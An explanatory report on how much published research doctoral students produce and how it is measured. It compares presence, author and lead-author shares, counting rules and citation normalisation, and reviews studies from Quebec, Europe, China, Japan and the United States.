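# How much published research doctoral students produce, and how far it is cited

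## What does it mean to say that doctoral students produced a paper?

A doctoral student is someone working towards a doctorate, the degree universities award for a substantial piece of original research. In Europe this usually takes three to four years of full-time work, according to *Using the Principles for Innovative Doctoral Training*, a report by ERA SGHRM, a European steering group on researchers' careers. The United States had 312,148 doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Demographic characteristics of graduate students, postdoctoral appointees, and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers*.

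Many of these students publish before they graduate. Larivière found in *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) that about 30% of the papers that Quebec's universities published in the natural and health sciences between 2000 and 2007 had at least one doctoral student as an author. Most papers have several authors, so this doesn't mean that students wrote 30% of the papers. Their share depends on how much of a joint paper one credits to the student on it. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, has several rules for dividing this credit, and they can give very different answers for the same set of papers.

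### Students, postdocs and professors

Doctoral students' daily work varies a good deal by field. In the natural and medical sciences, Larivière writes, students typically go to the laboratory every day and work on other people's projects as well as their own. A student's project is often one component of a larger one, and students have trouble telling their own work from their supervisor's. The thesis often consists of a series of journal articles, so publishing is part of earning the degree. In the social sciences and humanities, students more often work from home, see less of their supervisors and write a thesis in the form of a book. Established researchers in those fields are also less willing to share authorship with juniors who helped them. The same amount of student work will therefore lead to more journal articles with student authors in chemistry than in history.

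A postdoc, or postdoctoral researcher, already holds a doctorate. In a joint letter for two American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, Ruiz Bravo and Olsen (2007) defined a postdoc as a temporary period of "mentored advanced training" that builds the independence a researcher needs. By that definition postdocs are also trainees, though the reality too often differs, according to the National Academies' *The Disconnect Between the Ideal and Reality*. Postdocs are harder to identify when counting papers, because they go by many job titles, whereas universities keep a register of doctoral students. Black and Stephan (2010), in *The Economics of University Science and the Role of Foreign Graduate Students*, therefore treat their count of postdocs as a lower bound.

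Black and Stephan describe the American university laboratory as a pyramid, with the principal investigator at the top, then postdocs, then graduate students and undergraduates. The principal investigator is the professor whose name the laboratory usually carries, and who raises the money, mainly through grants, and chooses the people it pays for. Around 2007 each additional graduate student cost a laboratory roughly $37,000 a year and each additional postdoc roughly $52,000. In 415 laboratories affiliated with a nanotechnology center, the average group had twelve technical staff besides the professor, of whom half were graduate students and 16% were postdocs. The National Science Foundation encouraged this arrangement. Rita Colwell, who directed the agency from 1998 to 2004, recalled that in the 1980s it asked applicants to put graduate students on their budgets because it preferred paying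 for students to paying for technicians. European laboratories have relied more on permanent staff scientists, so a student's role in the work may differ there.

The professor does little of the bench work. *Accounting for Impact?*, a study of biomedical research in the Netherlands, describes the head of a laboratory as working mostly from an office, applying for grants, hiring and choosing promising topics, while junior colleagues and technicians carry out the experiments. Professors also tend to leave the teaching of techniques to others. Of the 32 students in *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, 26 had learned their experimental methods mainly from postdocs or more senior students. A student's paper can therefore depend on a postdoc's work even if the postdoc is not listed as an author.

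Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Task specialization across research careers*, which used authors' statements of who did what on 70,694 papers in medicine and the life sciences. Researchers in the first years of their careers were the most likely to have performed the experiments and analysed the data. Writing the paper and conceiving the experiments became more common with seniority. However, the study's "junior" group only roughly represents students, because it includes everyone within five years of a first publication, which will include many postdocs.

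### Author order

In many sciences, the order of the names on a paper reflects this division of work. *How do research faculty in the biosciences evaluate paper authorship criteria?* explains that the first author in the biosciences is usually the student, postdoc or research scientist who led the project and did most of the experiments and writing, and the last author is the head of the laboratory. Researchers move from first author to last as their careers progress. The physicists in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* were first or only author on about two-thirds of their papers in their first few years of publishing. After about thirty years, they were last author on 50–60% of their papers.

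Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, tested the convention without relying on what authors report about themselves. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors can define their own shorthand commands, or macros. If a macro from someone's earlier papers appears in a new joint paper, that person probably wrote the passage. Across more than 730,000 papers from 1991 to 2023, first authors contributed the most text. They concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors concentrated on the introduction and discussion. The method cannot identify the writing of a student on a first paper, who has no earlier macros to match. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased against junior authors, which suggests that when first authors are students, their lead is, if anything,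 larger than measured.

Some fields list authors alphabetically, so being listed first doesn't show who did most of the work. *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (Waltman, 2012) estimated how often authors do this on purpose. It corrected for chance, because two authors ranked by contribution will be in alphabetical order half the time. In 2011 only 3.7% of multi-author papers listed their authors alphabetically on purpose, but for 2007–2011 the figure was 73% in mathematics, 58% in economics and 57% in particle physics. Practice varies within computer science. Waltman's estimate for theoretical computer science was 33%, and *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that 11.2% of the computing journals and conferences in its data list authors alphabetically.

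Even where author order is supposed to follow contribution, people do not always apply the rule. In a survey by Macfarlane, which *Authorship ethics* (2021) reviews, 32% of respondents would have given first place to whoever needed it for their career, such as a research student. That practice makes students look more productive than they are. Author order is also a less reliable guide to what the first author did in large teams, according to research that *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023) summarises. First place is still the best widely available sign that a student led a paper, except in fields that list authors alphabetically.

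### Three shares and two ways of counting

Three percentages describe how much of a body of research has students behind it.

The *presence share* is the percentage of papers with at least one doctoral student as an author. The *author share* is the percentage of each paper's authors who are doctoral students, averaged across all papers. The *lead-author share* is the percentage of papers whose first author is a doctoral student, and it makes sense only in fields where the first author did the most work.

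In an invented example, a department publishes ten papers with five authors each, which gives 50 author places. Four papers have one student author and two have two, so students appear on six papers and fill eight of the 50 places. A student is first author on three papers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presence share | 6 of 10 papers | 60% |
| Author share | 8 of 50 author places | 16% |
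| Lead-author share | 3 of 10 papers | 30% |

All three figures are correct, although the largest is nearly four times the smallest. A dean arguing that students are indispensable will quote the first figure, and a sceptic will quote the second.

The shares are based on two rules for dividing credit. *Full counting* gives every author of a paper one whole paper of credit. *Fractional counting* divides one paper of credit among its authors. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, give the example of a five-author paper, where each author receives 1.00 under full counting and 0.20 under fractional counting. A third rule, first-author counting, gives 1.00 to the first author and nothing to the rest.

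In the invented department, fractional counting credits students with 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 papers out of ten, which matches their author share. The presence share applies the logic of full counting to students as a group. If all ten papers also have a professor on them, students took part in six papers and professors in ten, which adds up to sixteen papers when only ten exist. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports this as a common criticism of full counting. For the same reason, a presence share of 60% for students does not mean that everyone else's share is 40%.

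The presence share also rises as author lists get longer, even if students do no more than before. Suppose each author on a paper has a 16% chance of being a student, independently of the others. A paper with two authors then has a 29% chance of including a student, a paper with five has 58%, and a paper with ten has 83%. Differences in the length of author lists alone can therefore make comparisons between fields or decades badly misleading.

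The author share needs to weight papers equally because some teams are enormous. If one paper has two authors and another has a hundred, and each includes one student, pooling the author places gives 2 out of 102, or about 2%. Weighting the papers equally gives the average of 50% and 1%, or 25.5%. Without equal weights, a few huge physics collaborations could determine the figure for a whole university.

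Fractional counting is also inaccurate, because it assumes that everyone on a paper did the same amount of work. On a five-author paper, a student who ran every experiment and a colleague who supplied a chemical are each credited with 0.20 of a paper.

The share also depends on who counts as a student. The Quebec figure of about 30% is a presence share under full counting, and Larivière included papers that appeared up to a year after the student had graduated or left. That seems fair because journals publish slowly, but a study that stopped at graduation would find fewer student papers.

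### Citations

The shares treat a trivial paper and an important one alike. To compare their influence, bibliometricians mostly count citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one. Raw counts are of little use across fields, since a typical paper in the life sciences collects far more citations than one in information science, and older papers have had longer to collect them. The usual remedy is a *field-normalised citation score*. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, define its simplest form as a paper's actual citations divided by the expected number, meaning the average for papers of the same field and year. For two papers with 12 citations each:

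- field average of 8: 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5
- field average of 24: 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5

A score of 1 is average, so the first paper scored 50% above average and the second scored 50% below.

*How well does I3 perform for impact measurement* (2019) points out that citation distributions are always skewed, with a few papers receiving a large share of the total, so the average here is not typical. Suppose ten papers receive 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 60 citations. Their average is 8, so nine of the ten are below average and score less than 1. One highly cited paper can greatly raise the mean score of a small group of students.

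Someone must also decide what counts as a field. Waltman and van Eck show that a field can always be defined more narrowly, from information science to the study of citations to empirical work on citations, until each paper is compared only with nearly identical papers and the score is meaningless. They call the choice of how narrowly to define a field a normative decision. Web of Science, a large database of journals, sorts journals into about 250 fields, while one university ranking sorts papers into about 4,000.

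A citation shows that a later author knew of a paper and thought it worth listing, but not that this author used the result. The author may have cited the paper as a courtesy, as background or to object to it, and an engineer who relies on a method without publishing anything leaves no citation. Yang and colleagues note that citations credit the whole team, so they do not separate a student's contribution from a supervisor's. They also tend to favour established scientists over junior ones, which the sociologist Robert Merton named the Matthew effect. A student's paper may therefore be widely cited partly because its last author is famous.

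### Output value and training value

All of these measures describe papers, but European universities and ministries say a doctorate should also produce trained researchers. ERA SGHRM lists two outcomes of doctoral education: young researchers with proven skills and the research in the thesis. The German Rectors' Conference's *Joint Declaration on Doctoral Training in Europe* (2015) likewise includes both new knowledge and qualified people.

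*Output value* is the worth of the findings a student helps produce during the doctorate. *Training value* is the worth of the later research that the doctorate makes possible, beyond what the person would have done anyway. For example, if a programmer would have made the same discoveries at a company laboratory without a doctorate, the training value is close to zero, even if the programmer has a distinguished career.

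The number of papers doctoral students publish may not reflect how well they have learned to choose research problems. A student whose experiment fails may publish nothing and still learn how to choose a better question. Another may run a supervisor's experiments for four years and appear on a dozen papers without ever choosing a problem of their own. Yang and colleagues worry about the second case, because young scientists may find it harder to become independent if co-workers see them as the "muscle" of a project and not its "brain".

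The value of training is also much harder to observe, because it appears years later and often outside universities. According to ERA SGHRM, more than half of doctoral graduates in France, Germany and the United Kingdom take jobs outside academia. Some of the research they do there will never appear in a journal.

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers or users intend. Funders of university groups in this field need the distinction because a grant for doctoral students pays for both current research and the training of future researchers, and a group may be good at one but poor at the other.

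## What share of papers have a doctoral student among the authors?

Journals print authors' names and institutions, but not whether they are professors, postdocs or students. To work out what share of papers have a doctoral student among the authors, a researcher needs a list of doctoral students from another source and a way to find their papers. Until about 2010, researchers had mostly done this for single faculties, journals or subjects. Larivière did it for every university in Quebec, in what he describes as the first large-scale analysis of its kind.

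### The Quebec count

Quebec's education ministry gave Larivière the names of all 27,393 people enrolled in doctoral programmes at the province's universities between 2000 and 2007. He searched for these names in the author lists of Web of Science papers with at least one Quebec address. At the time the database recorded only surnames and initials, so a hypothetical student named Marie Tremblay would match every paper by any M. Tremblay in the province. The search produced 313,367 student-paper pairs, most of them wrong.

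To remove the false matches, Larivière used an earlier project in which he and his colleagues had assigned papers to Quebec's professors by hand. From those assignments, they knew which disciplines the members of each kind of department publish in. A chemistry student is unlikely to have written an article on medieval law, so an algorithm can discard that match without anyone reading the article.

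According to the article, the algorithm assigned at least one paper to 80% of the students. That cannot be literally true, because only 8,468 students, or 31%, had any paper left at the end. Larivière's doctoral thesis, *A bibliometric analysis of Quebec's PhD students' contribution* (2010), on which the article is based, gives a more plausible version, in which the algorithm attributed or rejected at least one paper for 88% of students. For many of them, presumably, it only rejected papers.

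Larivière and his assistants checked the remaining pairs by hand, judging each paper by its discipline and topic. They often searched for the original online to see the authors' full names and addresses. They kept about one pair in ten. The final set had 31,738 pairs and 25,159 different papers.

The published results use only the papers in this set that appeared while a student was enrolled or in the following year. Larivière also compared students with professors in the same fields.

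| Field | Papers with a doctoral student (presence share) | Students who published at least one paper | How many times likelier professors were to have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | about 30% | 63% | 1.1 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | about 30% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Social sciences | 19% | 10% | 3.8 |
| Arts and humanities | 13% | 4% | 7.4 |

The share of doctoral students who publish can differ widely from the share of papers with a student among the authors. Health students were much more likely to publish than students in the natural sciences and engineering, yet students were on about the same share of papers in both groups of fields. In the social sciences, only one student in ten published, but students were on almost one paper in five. The share of papers with a student author also depends on how many students a field has and how many papers everyone else writes. In Quebec,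 the social sciences had the most doctoral students of any group of fields, while health had the most papers.

The article's abstract gives the overall figure as "about a third", which seems to be rounded up from 30%. However, the thesis gives 33% for all disciplines combined. An average of the four field shares cannot be higher than the highest of them, so 33% is consistent with "about 30%" only if the latter was rounded down from a slightly larger number, or if the two calculations used different sets of papers. It is unclear from the article which explanation is right. "About 30% in the sciences and health" is safer to quote because it specifies the fields it covers.

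### How the method affects the figure

Full counting has the largest effect. A paper with one student among twenty authors adds as much to the presence share as a paper a student wrote alone. Student papers in Quebec averaged 18.9 authors, against 9.8 for other papers. Physics accounts for much of this gap. In the natural sciences and engineering, papers averaged more than 34 authors with a student and 23 without.

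Larivière takes the longer author lists as a sign that students benefit from the help of more experienced researchers. That may be so, but a long list is also more likely to include a student by chance. Members of large particle physics teams can sign an experiment's papers until a year after they leave, so a student's name on such a paper is poor evidence of what the student did.

The article doesn't report what share of authors were students, but its totals allow a rough estimate. The final set had 31,738 pairs for 25,159 papers, or about 1.26 students per student paper. If every paper had five authors, students would hold about 25% of the author places on student papers and about 8% of those on all papers, because 30% of papers had a student author. The share across all papers would be about 13% with three authors per paper and about 4% with ten. In each case, students' share of author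 places is less than half the share of papers with a student author.

Larivière's extra year after students leave also raises the count by including some papers from the first year of a postdoc. Papers published at the start of the enrolment period include some based on a master's project. But the count misses a thesis chapter that takes two years to get through a journal's review. The figure could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of work done during the doctorate.

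The register Larivière used listed only Quebec's students, which also lowers the figure. A paper by a Montreal professor and a doctoral student in Toronto or Paris counts as having no student, unless a Quebec student was also on it. The presence share is therefore the percentage of Quebec papers with a *Quebec* doctoral student. The percentage with a doctoral student from anywhere must be higher, because many papers have authors in several countries.

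Counting only journal articles affects the student share differently in different fields. Larivière cites a survey by Gemme and Gingras (2008) of 104 graduate students in Quebec, including master's students, in which 55% had contributed to a conference paper and 41% to a journal article, but only 5% to a book chapter and 2% to a book. Leaving out conference papers therefore probably lowers the student share, especially in computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Leaving out books probably raises it in the humanities, where professors write most of them. Web of Science also covers work in languages other than English poorly, which affects the share in mainly French-speaking Quebec, but it is hard to say whether it raises or lowers it.

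Larivière compared students with professors to deal with this problem of coverage. If the database misses historians' books, it misses them for professors and students alike, so the large gap between the two groups in the humanities must have another cause. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, however, because most professors had all eight years to publish a paper, while a student who enrolled in 2007 had a few months. This lowers the percentages of students who published but does not affect the presence shares.

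Finally, some errors must remain in the matching. Papers wrongly left matched to a student raise the share, and papers wrongly removed lower it. The article gives no estimate of either kind of error.

### Why the fields differ

Larivière attributes the gaps mainly to article-based theses and teamwork, both of which are more common in the natural and health sciences. In his data, about 99% of student papers in health and in the natural sciences and engineering had more than one author, compared with about 10% of papers in the humanities. He says there is little data on how common article-based theses are.

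Funding also seems to matter. In the thesis, Larivière found that students were most likely to publish in the specialties where professors received the most research funding. Funding could have this effect through research assistantships, which pay students to work on a professor's project. Larivière reviews a 1996 survey of more than 9,000 American doctoral students, in which Nettles and Millett found that 82% of engineering students and 69% of students in science and mathematics had worked as research assistants, compared with 49% in the social sciences and 33% in the humanities. Research assistants published more than other students in every field except the humanities.

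Supervisors' involvement in choosing the topic probably explains little of the difference between fields. Gemme and Gingras found that supervisors had helped to define the research project of 95% of students in applied science and engineering, and 88% in the social sciences and humanities. But science students tended to choose a supervisor before a topic, so their topic was likely to be part of the supervisor's programme, whereas students in the social sciences and humanities tended to choose a topic and then look for someone willing to supervise it.

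These causes are hard to separate because they occur together. A laboratory with a large grant can pay assistants, who work on shared projects, become co-authors and then use the articles as thesis chapters. The difference between the social sciences and the humanities is slight evidence that teamwork itself has an effect. Students in both fields mostly write book-length theses, yet social science students publish more often, and Larivière points out that quantitative methods give them more opportunities to collaborate.

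### Earlier counts

Most of the studies that Larivière reviews are small, and they measure different things. Cursiefen and Altunbas (1998) came closest to measuring the share of papers with a student author across a whole institution. They searched the medical database Medline for the papers of one German medical faculty from 1993 to 1995, and found that 316 of the 1,128 papers (28%) had a medical student as an author. That is close to the Quebec figure for health, but a Canadian university would not count these medical students as doctoral students.

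Blunt and Lee (1994) studied *Adult Education Quarterly* and its predecessor, where graduate students wrote or co-wrote 128 articles, or 46% of the total, between 1969 and 1988. This is far above Quebec's 19% for the social sciences, and long author lists can't be the reason, because 55% of the student articles had one student as their only author. A journal close to graduate programmes in a small field may attract a lot of thesis work. Whitley, Oddi and Terrell (1998) surveyed people who had published in *Nursing Research* between 1987 and 1991 and found that 31.6% were students. That figure is a percentage of authors, so it is closer to an author share than to a presence share. If students held nearly a third of the author places, they were probably on well over a third of the papers.

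Other researchers measured the share of students who publish, as in the third column of the Quebec table. Lee (2000) found that about 85% of 1995 doctoral graduates in analytical chemistry had published at least one paper during their studies, compared with 50% in experimental psychology and 35% in American literature. In Nettles and Millett's survey, 47% of engineering students and 44% of science students had published a journal article, compared with 22% in the social sciences and 19% in the humanities.

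Lee's percentages are higher than Quebec's partly because he looked only at people who had finished their doctorates. Nettles and Millett, like Larivière, included students at various stages. Their 44–47% for science and engineering is close to his 40%, but their 19% for the humanities is well above his 4%. They asked students about all their articles, including those in journals that Web of Science doesn't cover, which may explain part of the difference.

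The ranking of fields is similar across these studies, with the laboratory sciences at the top and the humanities near the bottom. The shares themselves vary far too much between studies for an average to be meaningful.

### Newer data from Europe and China

Many countries now have electronic catalogues of doctoral theses, giving researchers a new list of names to match. Teams at six European institutions have used these catalogues for seven countries. DOC-TRACK's *STEM Doctoral Graduates and Inventive Activities in European Countries* (2025), the final report of their project for the European Patent Office, covers 1.1 million theses from 2000 to 2020 in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine.

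Like Larivière, the teams had trouble with shared names. They first paired each graduate with every author in Scopus, another large database of publications, who had the same name or a common variant of it. They dropped authors who had published nothing between three years before the thesis defence and five years after it, as well as names that produced an extreme number of matches. Annotators then checked a random sample of between 4,058 and 11,284 pairs for each country by hand, using sources such as university web pages and LinkedIn.

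The teams used these checked pairs to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were up to twelve clues per pair, including whether the author had published with the graduate's supervisor, whether the author had worked at the graduate's university, and how similar the titles of the thesis and the papers were.

The teams set aside a tenth of the checked pairs to test the program. Precision is the percentage of accepted matches that were correct, and recall is the percentage of correct matches that the program accepted. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, as DOC-TRACK acknowledges, because the test included only pairs that had passed the earlier filters.

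| Country | Theses, 2000–2020 | Precision | Recall | Graduates with at least one publication, during or after the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 166,607 | 96.1% | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| Italy | 106,500 | 97.2% | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| United Kingdom | 214,036 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 74.1% |
| Spain | 113,772 | 96.2% | 89.5% | 70.9% |
| Austria | 29,496 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Netherlands | 53,925 | 99.0% | 95.3% | 65.4% |
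| Germany | 420,927 | 93.5% | 87.8% | 58.9% |

About 80% of French graduates had published during the doctoral period, which DOC-TRACK defines as three years before the defence to one year after it. In Austria, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, the share was generally between 50% and 80% and tended to rise over time. Germany followed the same pattern once the teams left out medicine.

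These figures are well above Quebec's 40% for the natural sciences and engineering, but the difference doesn't show that European students publish more. The European teams counted only people who had completed a doctorate, while Larivière counted beginners and people who never finished as well. The European teams also included all types of publication, and most of their graduates finished after his study had ended.

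Some of the differences between countries also come from the data. Few French researchers share a name, which makes them easier to match, and the French catalogue is unusually complete. The Dutch catalogue often has only initials. In Germany, 49% of the theses are in medicine, because German universities count the dissertation medical students write at the end of their first degree as doctoral, whereas other countries count it as a master's thesis. Many of the medical students counted in Cursiefen and Altunbas's 28% may therefore have been working towards a German doctorate, though not one that Quebec's register would have included.

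Other differences are probably real, and they can change quickly. In Italy the percentage of graduates who published during the doctorate rose steadily from the mid-2000s, to more than 80% in the latest cohorts. DOC-TRACK links the rise to national evaluations that tied university funding and academic posts to publication records. In Spain the percentage fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, when a new time limit on doctorates made many long-standing students rush to finish. If rules like these can change the figures within a few years, the Quebec results for 2000–2007 may not describe Quebec today.

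DOC-TRACK's percentages are shares of graduates, however, and the share of papers with a doctoral student among the authors cannot be inferred from them. In Quebec, 63% of health students and 40% of science and engineering students published, yet each group was on about 30% of its field's papers. Someone could calculate the share of papers from the European data by collecting all the papers that graduates published during their doctorates, removing duplicates and dividing the count by the country's total. The result would be a minimum, because thesis catalogues leave out people who are still studying or who left without a degree.

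The number of people starting a doctorate in China rose nearly fivefold, from 32,093 in 2001 to 153,275 in 2023, according to *The value of interdisciplinary exposure* (Cao, 2026). The student share of Chinese papers may not have risen as much, because the output of the country's other researchers also grew.

Cao's own data avoid the problem of shared names because they come from the publication lists that Chinese doctoral students usually put at the end of their dissertations. Cao took the papers of 1,418 accounting students from these lists. The method depends on students reporting their papers accurately, and it left out 424 dissertations that had no list. Some of the students who wrote them may have had no papers to report, in which case the sample overstates how productive accounting students are. Like the European teams, Cao measured output per student, and for one subject only.

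Both datasets are much newer than Larivière's, but they can't replace the Quebec count because neither gives a percentage of a country's papers or starts from a register of everyone enrolled in every field. Larivière said in Times Higher Education's *Worth the paper it's written on?* (2011) that he thought other countries would produce similar numbers. That was a reasonable guess for places with similar universities. In the mid-2000s Canada had almost as many doctoral students as full-time professors. A country with twice as many students per professor would probably have a doctoral student on a larger share of its papers, even if each student published no more.

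### Years since first publication

Researchers who have no list of students often use career age, the number of years since an author's first publication, which can be calculated from a publication database. Nane, Larivière and Costas point out in *Predicting the age of researchers using bibliometric data* (2017) that bibliometric data generally lack authors' ages, so researchers often use the year of first publication instead. Using career age to identify students requires the further assumption that authors with a low career age are students.

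Smoliński, Ottmann and colleagues (2022), in *Counting stars*, used career age to study 118,461 papers published between 1991 and 2020 in twenty leading marine and fisheries science journals. They found that 80.1% had at least one early-career author, meaning someone no more than six years past a first publication. The Quebec figure for papers with a student author in the natural sciences and engineering is about 30%. Much of the gap is probably due to the definition, since "early-career" includes people who aren't students, but the two studies also differ in field, country and period.

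Under the six-year rule, a student who publishes a first paper in the third year of a four-year doctorate counts as an early-career author until about five years after graduating. Most of the papers that count as early-career will therefore come from years as a postdoc, a government scientist or a young professor. The rule also includes technicians and master's students who publish once. It can even include some senior researchers because, as DOC-TRACK notes, Scopus may give one person two author records, and the second makes that person look like a newcomer.

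Smoliński and colleagues based the six-year limit on publishing history, not enrolment. They used the median time since first publication among 122 members of a network for early-career scientists in the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. All 122 had described themselves as early-career, yet a large part of the group was already past the limit. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a limit of eleven years, which covered about 90% of the members, the early-career shares were higher.

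The figure also depends on which publications are counted. Early-career authors were on 81.1% of ordinary research articles but only 63.2% of review articles, so a database with a higher proportion of reviews would give a lower figure. The twenty journals were the most cited in the field, and Smoliński and colleagues suspect that early-career scientists publish more often in lower-ranked ones. If so, 80.1% is too low for the field as a whole.

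Career age is more useful for trends, as long as the definition stays the same. Between 1991 and 2020, the percentage of papers with an early-career author rose by about 11%, but early-career scientists' average share of the authors on a paper fell from 48% to 35%. The average number of authors per paper grew from 2.36 to 5.92. The number of early-career authors per paper almost doubled, from 1.15 to 2.20, but the number of senior authors grew faster.

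As author lists get longer, the share of papers with at least one early-career author can rise even while the share of authors who are early-career falls. If two authors each have a 48% chance of being early-career, independently of each other, the paper has a 73% chance of including at least one early-career author. With six authors and a 35% chance each, that chance is 92%.

Career age, counted from an author's first paper, would miss most doctoral students in the humanities. Only 4% of Quebec's arts and humanities students published a paper indexed in Web of Science during their doctorate. For nearly all the others, the count would begin after they left university or never, so an "early-career" author in a history journal is most likely no longer a student.

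## How often is a doctoral student the lead author?

The lead-author share is a stricter measure than the presence share because the student must be first author. It also doesn't automatically rise as author lists get longer. Except for papers with joint first authors, each paper has one first author, so the shares of students, postdocs, professors and everyone else add up to 100%.

To calculate the share of papers with a doctoral student as lead author, researchers need to know whether the first author was a doctoral student and whether that person did the most work. Black and Stephan searched the web to find out what positions the authors held, while a team in Japan and the United States sent authors a questionnaire.

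### First authors in *Science*

Black and Stephan selected the 159 research papers in 22 issues of the journal *Science*, from November 2007 to May 2008, whose last author worked at an American university. They then looked up each author's position, most often on the web page of the last author's laboratory, which usually lists students, postdocs and technicians by name. Of the papers with more than one author, 141 had a first author in the United States, and Black and Stephan found the positions of 136 of these first authors.

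| Position of first author | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 57 | 42% |
| Graduate student | 41 | 30% |
| Student or postdoc, unclear which | 4 | 3% |
| Professor, staff scientist or other | 34 | 25% |

Black and Stephan, who were studying students and postdocs together, add up the first three rows and report that 75% of the first authors were in one of the two groups. This combined figure is easy to misread as the students' share. Graduate students led 30% of these papers, or 33% if all four unclear cases were students, which is fewer than postdocs led.

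The 30% figure is based on only 136 papers, so chance alone could easily move it anywhere from about 22% to 38%. It may also include a few master's students, because Black and Stephan counted all graduate students together.

Students were still overrepresented among first authors, though less so than postdocs. On the 133 papers with nine or fewer authors, graduate students held 20% of the American authorships for which the author's status was known, and postdocs held 22%. The comparison with first authors is rough, because the first-author figures also include 26 papers with ten or more authors, for which Black and Stephan recorded only the first and last authors.

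They relied on the usual convention that the first author did the most work. That seems reasonable for these papers, since only 26 of the 159 listed their authors alphabetically. Nineteen of those had just two authors, so many of them could have been in that order by chance.

A bigger problem is that *Science* is not a typical journal. In 2007 it accepted 6.6% of the articles it received. Of the 159 last authors, 16 were at Harvard or its medical school and another 17 were at Berkeley or Stanford. Laboratories at such universities can attract many postdocs, and a professor may prefer to give a promising project to someone who has already completed one. The student share could therefore be lower in *Science* than in ordinary journals. *Science* also gives about 60% of its space to the life sciences and 40% to the physical sciences, so we can learn almost nothing from the count about economics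 or history.

### A survey of authors in Japan and the United States

In *Contributions of young scholars in team-based scientific research*, Igami, Nagaoka and Walsh (2013) used a much larger and more varied set of papers. They drew a random sample of ordinary papers that entered Web of Science between 2001 and 2006 and had at least one address in Japan or the United States. They drew a separate sample from the most cited 1% of papers in each field. They sent a questionnaire to the corresponding author of each paper.

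The surveys ran from late 2009 to early 2011. In Japan, 2,081 people replied (27.2% of those contacted), and in the United States, 2,329 did (26.3%). The questionnaire asked for each author's academic position. If a paper had more than six authors, it asked about the first, last and corresponding authors and a random selection of the others, up to six people in all.

It also asked whether the paper listed its authors in order of contribution. Igami and colleagues could therefore leave out papers with any other order, such as alphabetical, instead of assuming that the first author had done the most. This left 606 of the 991 ordinary papers from American universities and 849 of the 1,143 from Japanese universities. The results below are for these papers, all in the natural sciences, including medicine.

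| Field | US papers | Led by a student | Led by a postdoc | Japanese papers | Led by a student | Led by a postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 298 | 37.9% | 15.4% | 448 | 22.3% | 8.7% |
| Life sciences | 177 | 33.3% | 27.1% | 270 | 34.1% | 11.1% |
| Medicine | 131 | 10.7% | 14.5% | 131 | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| All natural sciences | 606 | 30.7% | 18.6% | 849 | 25.5% | 9.5% |

Students led more papers than postdocs in both countries, the reverse of the pattern in *Science*. The exception was American medicine, where students led only 14 of the 131 papers. This may be partly because medical teams often have no students. Later in 2013 Igami, Nagaoka and Walsh published a longer version of the study in Japanese, *Participations and contributions of young scholars in scientific research*. In its Japanese sample, 48% of ordinary medical papers with more than one author had neither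 a student nor a postdoc as an author, compared with 17% in chemistry.

Postdocs led a larger share of papers in *Science* than the survey would suggest. If the survey's American papers had the journal's mix of 60% life sciences and 40% physical sciences, students would have led about 35% of them and postdocs about 22%. In *Science*, students led 30% and postdocs 42%. The student figures are close, given the small number of *Science* papers, but the postdoc share is nearly twice as high. Postdocs in elite journals seem to take the place mostly of senior researchers as first authors, and to a lesser extent of students. This fits with the survey's highly cited papers, which postdocs also led more often than ordinary ones.

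### Who counts as a student in the survey

"Students" in the table includes master's students and undergraduates as well as doctoral students. Igami and colleagues pooled them because the American sample had few students below doctoral level. Pooling has a much greater effect on the figures for Japan, where students often do research before starting a doctorate. In Japanese chemistry, 41% of ordinary papers with more than one author came from teams of senior researchers with master's students or undergraduates, but no doctoral students or postdocs.

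The survey does separate doctoral students from other students when it reports the positions of all authors, which allows a rough estimate of how many papers doctoral students led. On ordinary American papers, doctoral students held 14.4% of the author places, and master's students and undergraduates together held 4.8%. Doctoral students therefore held three-quarters of all student places. If they also held three-quarters of the students' first places, they led about 23% of the papers. Doctoral students probably lead more often than undergraduates, so the true figure should lie between 23% and 30.7%, the share led by students at all levels.

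In Japan, doctoral students held 10.1% of the author places and other students held 9.9%. The same calculation gives a range of about 13% to 25.5%. The Japanese figure for students is therefore a poor estimate for doctoral students alone, while the American one is probably close.

Nearly three-quarters of the people contacted did not reply, which adds further uncertainty because there is no way to tell from the replies whether nonrespondents worked with students more or less often than respondents. Respondents also had to remember who had been a student on a paper that was between three and ten years old. They probably remembered the first author's rough career stage, but they could easily have confused a late doctoral student with a new postdoc.

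### Several answers from the same survey

These are the survey's figures for ordinary papers from American universities:

| Measure | Result | Papers included |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a student of any level | 54.3% | 897 with more than one author |
| Papers with a doctoral student (presence share) | about 43% | 897 with more than one author |
| Papers led by a student of any level | 30.7% | 606 with authors in order of contribution |
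| Author places held by students of any level | 19.2% | 991, including single-author papers |
| Author places held by doctoral students (author share) | 14.4% | 991, including single-author papers |

The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, partly because some figures cover all students and others only doctoral students, and partly because the counting rules differ. The figures also come from different sets of papers, so it isn't safe to subtract one row from another or treat the rows as parts of a whole.

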